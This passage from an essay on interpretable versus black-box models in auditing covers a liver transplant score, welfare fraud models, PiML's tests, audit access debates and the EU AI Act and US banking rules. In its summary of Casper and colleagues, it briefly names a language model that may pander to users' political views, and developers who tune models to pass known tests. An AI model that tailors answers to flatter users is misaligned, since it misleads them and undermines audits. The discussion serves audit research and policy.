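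A committee has since reviewed the whole scheme. Its recommendations include several described in PSC Support's *NLOS*, a patient charity's reply to a draft from September 2025. The committee recommends that the scheme stop using age as an unadjusted variable, use a simpler score to measure need, including quality of life, and give patients a public calculator and a way to appeal. The charity also complains that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened. Narayanan and colleagues are wary of dropping age, because removing a sensitive feature from a model often fails to remove a bias. The five-year cap would remain a problem in any score that kept it, since younger patients may also differ from older ones in their blood tests and diagnoses.

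The committee had finished its work by the turn of 2026. In the *Medical Director Bulletin* for December 2025 and January 2026, Manas (2025) announced that the project would move to implementation under Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford. Rowe had co-written the critical letter to *The Lancet*. A new design had therefore been agreed in outline, but it was not yet in use for patients.

### A seizure score for comparison

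Defenders of interpretable models often cite 2HELPS2B as a success. RiskSLIM produced this seizure score for intensive care. The score gives points for five patterns in a recording of the patient's brain waves and for a history of seizures, up to a total of 7. A higher total means a greater risk of a seizure, and doctors can use it to decide how long to keep recording.

2HELPS2B is shorter than the other two models, and its predictions are easier to check. If doctors keep recording, they find out within days whether the patient had a seizure. The label in Amsterdam was an employee's judgement, and the liver score depends on how long people would have lived without a transplant, which cannot be observed for the many who received one. A hospital can check 2HELPS2B by grouping its patients by their totals and comparing the predicted risk with the share who had a seizure. It would have to keep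 recording low-scoring patients long enough to catch the seizures that the score failed to predict.

Three cases can't show how often interpretable models succeed. No one ran a black-box model on the same decisions as Smart Check or the liver score, so we don't know whether it would have had the same faults or how long people would have taken to find them. The two failures do show that a readable model that omits every protected attribute can still treat groups unequally, and that sensible-looking regressions can combine to produce an absurd prediction.

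The choice of cases is also skewed, so a tally of known faults would make the most careful authorities look the worst. We know about Smart Check's faults in such detail because Amsterdam looked for bias and let journalists see what it found. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

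## What does a check need besides an interpretable model?

Rotterdam could have counted how many people its welfare model flagged in each group without understanding how the model worked. Anyone who credits interpretability for a successful check should therefore first ask whether a tester could have run the same check on a black box.

### The same check on a black box

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues that people mostly want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as preventing discrimination, and can often pursue those goals directly. For example, a lender can compare error rates between groups and adjust the model until the gap closes, without following the model's calculation.

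*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, which lets the auditor run the system and see its outputs. Such tests show how any kind of model actually behaves. They are useful even for interpretable models, because the software in use may not match the formula on paper. For instance, running the UK's liver program on a few cases with known answers might have caught the accidental change in 2019.

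Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor can't learn enough from a model's outputs alone. A limited number of queries can reveal a fault, but can't rule one out without further assumptions. The results also depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

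They recommend giving auditors white-box access, which means access to the model's internal numbers, and "outside-the-box" access, which covers things like training data, code and internal test results. One of their examples is a language model that may pander to its users' political views. An auditor who can only ask the model questions can only collect examples of answers that do or don't pander. With white-box access, she can train a classifier to predict from the model's internal numbers whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to the user's politics, although a better classifier might still succeed.

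Casper and colleagues use "black box" to describe how much of a model an auditor is allowed to see, while Rudin's definition also includes models that nobody can understand. COMPAS is a weighted sum, according to its documentation, so people could probably understand it if the company published it. Anyone can inspect a language model with published weights, but nobody can understand it. Most of Casper and colleagues' argument therefore supports access to any model, whether or not it is interpretable.

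Interpretability affects how much an auditor gains from that access. If the model is additive and has no pair terms, she can confirm that sex never directly affects the output by looking at one curve. If the model is a neural network and she has its weights, she needs a verifier, which may run out of time. If she can only query the model, she has to try every combination of inputs, which is feasible only for very small models.

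Krishnan's argument therefore works well for error rates, which a tester has to measure on data anyway, but less well for claims about every possible input. It also assumes that somebody has stated the goal, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted interpretability for requirements that nobody had managed to write down.

### Clarity and reliability

For Leblanc, an interpretable model offers "clarity, not a guarantee". He illustrates the limits of reading a model with four small datasets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. Fitting a straight line to any of them gives roughly

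$$y = 3 + 0.5x$$

In one dataset the points scatter around this line, as a linear model assumes. In another they follow a curve. In a third, all the points but one lie on a different straight line, and the remaining point pulls the fitted line away from that one. In the last, all the points but one have the same value of $x$, so a single point determines the slope. A reader of the formula knows exactly what the model computes, but can't tell which dataset it came from or whether a straight line was a sensible choice, though a plot of the data would show both.

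Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that good test results are not enough either. Models that fit the same data can disagree about new cases, so any estimate of a model's future errors rests on assumptions that the data can't fully justify, for example that next year's patients will resemble this year's. People need to know what those assumptions are in order to judge them.

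A logistic regression has a fairly short list of assumptions, mainly the features, the form of the equation and the kind of cases it covers. For a deep neural network, nobody knows which details of the training affect the predictions, so a complete list may have to include billions of parameters. It is also harder to say where the network applies. If a hospital's regression was fitted only to adults, the hospital can refuse to use it for a child, but a network that has learned its own features from images has no list of features to compare a new case with.

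Scorzato concludes that a model must be interpretable before anyone can plausibly assess its reliability. He calls a model interpretable if its assumptions are few and simple, whether or not a person can follow every step. A physics simulation, for example, may take millions of steps, but a few equations determine them all. Causal claims also depend on assumptions, and even a short formula doesn't contain the causal graph that would justify such claims.

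The word "precondition" seems too strong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anybody knew how it worked, and they had good reason to think it worked. A hospital could likewise test a black box by letting randomly chosen wards use it and comparing their patients' health with that of patients in the other wards. Scorzato could reply that a drug trial's assumptions are easy to state, since doctors can describe its patients by age, illness and dose. He accepts black boxes where something else checks their answers, as when a network suggests drugs that a laboratory then tests. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* examines a similar choice in medicine between reliabilism, which puts a model's proven reliability first, and interpretability by design.

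### Tests for models that people can already read

Banks routinely test models before using them, including models they can read. Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Diagnostics*, present a program that can train interpretable models, such as explainable boosting machines, and then test them. They say that several financial institutions have adopted it. In their view, interpretable models tend to have a sounder design but still need testing. Besides measuring accuracy and overfitting, PiML runs these tests:

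| Test | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Weak regions | Divides the cases by one or two features and looks for segments with large errors |
| Reliability | Calculates how uncertain each prediction is and picks out the least certain cases |
| Robustness | Adds random errors to the inputs and measures how far performance falls |
| Resilience | Measures how far performance falls when the cases differ from the original data |
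| Fairness | Compares groups and can adjust the model to narrow the gap between them |

None of these tests uses the model's internal structure. If a user loads an interpretable model from another program, PiML treats it as a black box and can't display its structure, but all the tests still run. Since version 0.6, PiML can test a model from its predictions alone.

For example, PiML's *Robustness* page describes a robustness test on a feature with three categories that contain 30, 30 and 40 per cent of the cases. The program selects each case with a probability of 0.3 and draws a new category for it in the same proportions. Suppose the categories are renters, people who live with relatives, and homeowners, and a bank's model flags every renter and no one else.

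1. A selected renter has a 70 per cent chance of receiving a different category, so 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 per cent of renters lose their flag.
2. A selected person from either of the other categories has a 30 per cent chance of becoming a renter, so 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of them gain a flag.
3. Renters make up 30 per cent of the cases, so the share of predictions that change is 0.3 × 21 + 0.7 × 9 = 12.6 per cent.
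4. If the model was right about 80 per cent of the people in every category, it is now right about only 20 per cent of those whose prediction changed. Its accuracy falls from 80 per cent to 0.874 × 80 + 0.126 × 20 = 72.4 per cent.

Anybody could do this calculation for such a simple model. For a neural network, the program alters the cases and counts the mistakes. Either way, the result is an average over random errors, whereas the robustness proofs described earlier cover the worst error within a limit. Real errors may also follow a pattern, as when a careless clerk records people who live with relatives as renters but never makes the opposite mistake.

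The reliability test uses split conformal prediction. In the simplest version, a developer might hold back 1,000 cases and find that 900 of the predictions are within 0.2 of the true value. A range of 0.2 on either side of a new prediction should then contain the true value about 90 per cent of the time. PiML compares the widths of such ranges, and in an example on its *Reliability* page, it classifies predictions as unreliable if their range is wider than 1.1 × 0.233, or about 0.256. The 90 per cent figure holds only if new cases come from the same population as the held-back ones, which is one of the assumptions Scorzato wants people to examine.

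The search for weak regions can raise false alarms. If the program divides every pair of 23 features into 25 segments, it examines more than 6,000 segments, and some will look weak by chance. The search can also miss a fault that appears only when three features combine, such as one that affects only immigrant mothers with part-time jobs.

In medicine, Liu and colleagues (2022) proposed a broader procedure in *The medical algorithmic audit*. The auditors first establish how a hospital intends to use a system, how it could fail and what each failure could do to a patient. They then examine its errors, compare subgroups of patients and try to provoke failures with altered inputs. They consider what a missed fracture or a false alarm would mean for the patient, whereas an accuracy figure may count each as one mistake. An auditor following this procedure for the liver score would have had good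 reason to run the same patient through the program with and without cancer. The procedure also works for black boxes, although a readable formula could suggest which failures to look for.

### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act sets separate requirements for data, transparency and performance in high-risk systems. Article 10 requires developers to use relevant and sufficiently representative data and to examine them for possible biases. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life.

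Article 13 comes closest to mandating interpretability, but it doesn't require a model that a person can follow. A developer could plausibly satisfy it with a black box, clear instructions and suitable explanations of the output. An interpretable model still has to meet Articles 10 and 15. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, developers assess their own systems without an outside auditor.

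These requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them shortly before then. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though separate rules apply to public authorities.

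Technical standards for the EU AI Act are still to come. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that developers who follow the published standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The standards could therefore determine which robustness tests a credit model has to pass. The Act's new dates will apply even if the standards are late.

In April 2026, three US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes two parts of validation. One examines whether a model's design is sound, and the guidance mentions "interpretability measures" and comparison with other models among the practical ways to do this. The other, outcomes analysis, compares the model's outputs with what happened. Under the guidance, banks should also monitor models in use and have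 them challenged by experts who are independent enough to object and influential enough to get changes made.

Under the guidance, then, interpretable models still need testing. The guidance slightly favours simple models, because it treats complexity as a source of risk and calls for more rigorous testing of complex models. A bank could take this as a reason to test a readable model less. The liver score shows why that would be dangerous, since its separate regressions all looked reasonable.

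The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. It also leaves out generative AI, simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical basis. A loan score whose points a manager chose by hand might therefore fall outside it, though such a score can be as unfair as one fitted to data.

### Who has what the auditor needs

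An auditor may have permission to read a model and still lack most of what a check requires.

| What the auditor needs | A question it helps to answer | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| The formula or the weights | Can sex ever change a decision? | The developer |
| The running system | Does the software follow the published formula? | The organisation using it |
| The code that prepares the data | Why does the risk drop at a PFratio of 332? | The developer |
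| Group labels | Do false positive rates differ by ethnic origin? | Often nobody |
| Outcomes | Did the people whom the model flagged default? | The organisation using it, for some cases |
| Knowledge of the subject | Could asthma really protect patients? | Doctors and other experts |

Even a bank may not have all this for a model it has bought. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that sellers may withhold code, data or methods as trade secrets, but it still expects banks to understand the model's design and check its results.

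Outcomes can be missing because of the model itself. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can't count how many reliable people it turned away. It could lend to a small random sample of those it would normally refuse, but that costs money.

Comparing groups also takes many cases. Suppose a model has a false positive rate of 10 per cent in group A and 15 per cent in group B. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this gap with a standard statistical test, an auditor needs about 680 people from each group who should not be flagged. If group B makes up 5 per cent of applicants and four fifths of that group should not be flagged, the auditor needs the outcomes and group labels of about 17,000 applicants.

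European privacy law restricts the use of some of these labels, such as ethnic origin and health, which are special categories of data with extra protection, but sex and age aren't in those categories. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Omnibus widened an exception for finding and correcting bias. It used to cover only developers of high-risk systems, but now covers developers and users of AI systems generally, if the processing is strictly necessary. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for tight limits and safeguards when they commented on the proposal in January 2026, according to the National Law Review.

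A wider exception for companies doesn't give outside auditors the data. The original 2024 version even barred developers from passing such data to other parties. Under such a rule, an auditor has to send her tests to whoever holds the data, as the journalists in Amsterdam did when the city ran their code and returned only totals. Casper and colleagues describe a refinement in which auditors first get full access to a mock model and mock data, so they can develop their tests before the company runs them on the real ones. This helps auditors catch mistakes in their code, but they still have to trust the company to run the tests honestly.

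Auditors could instead work at the company's offices, where they can examine the real model and data without taking copies. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. Financial auditors also see confidential records, under contracts that include penalties for leaks and laws that restrict conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues want audit reports to state what access the auditors had, because finding no fault is much weaker evidence if they could only send the model queries.

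They expect companies to limit access unless the law requires it. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, public authorities can obtain a high-risk system's documentation and its training and test data. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and tests based on the data and documentation have not been enough. For an additive model, the documentation could contain every curve, so an authority might not need the code to check how the model uses age. It might still need the code to discover that someone had filled in missing test results with an average.
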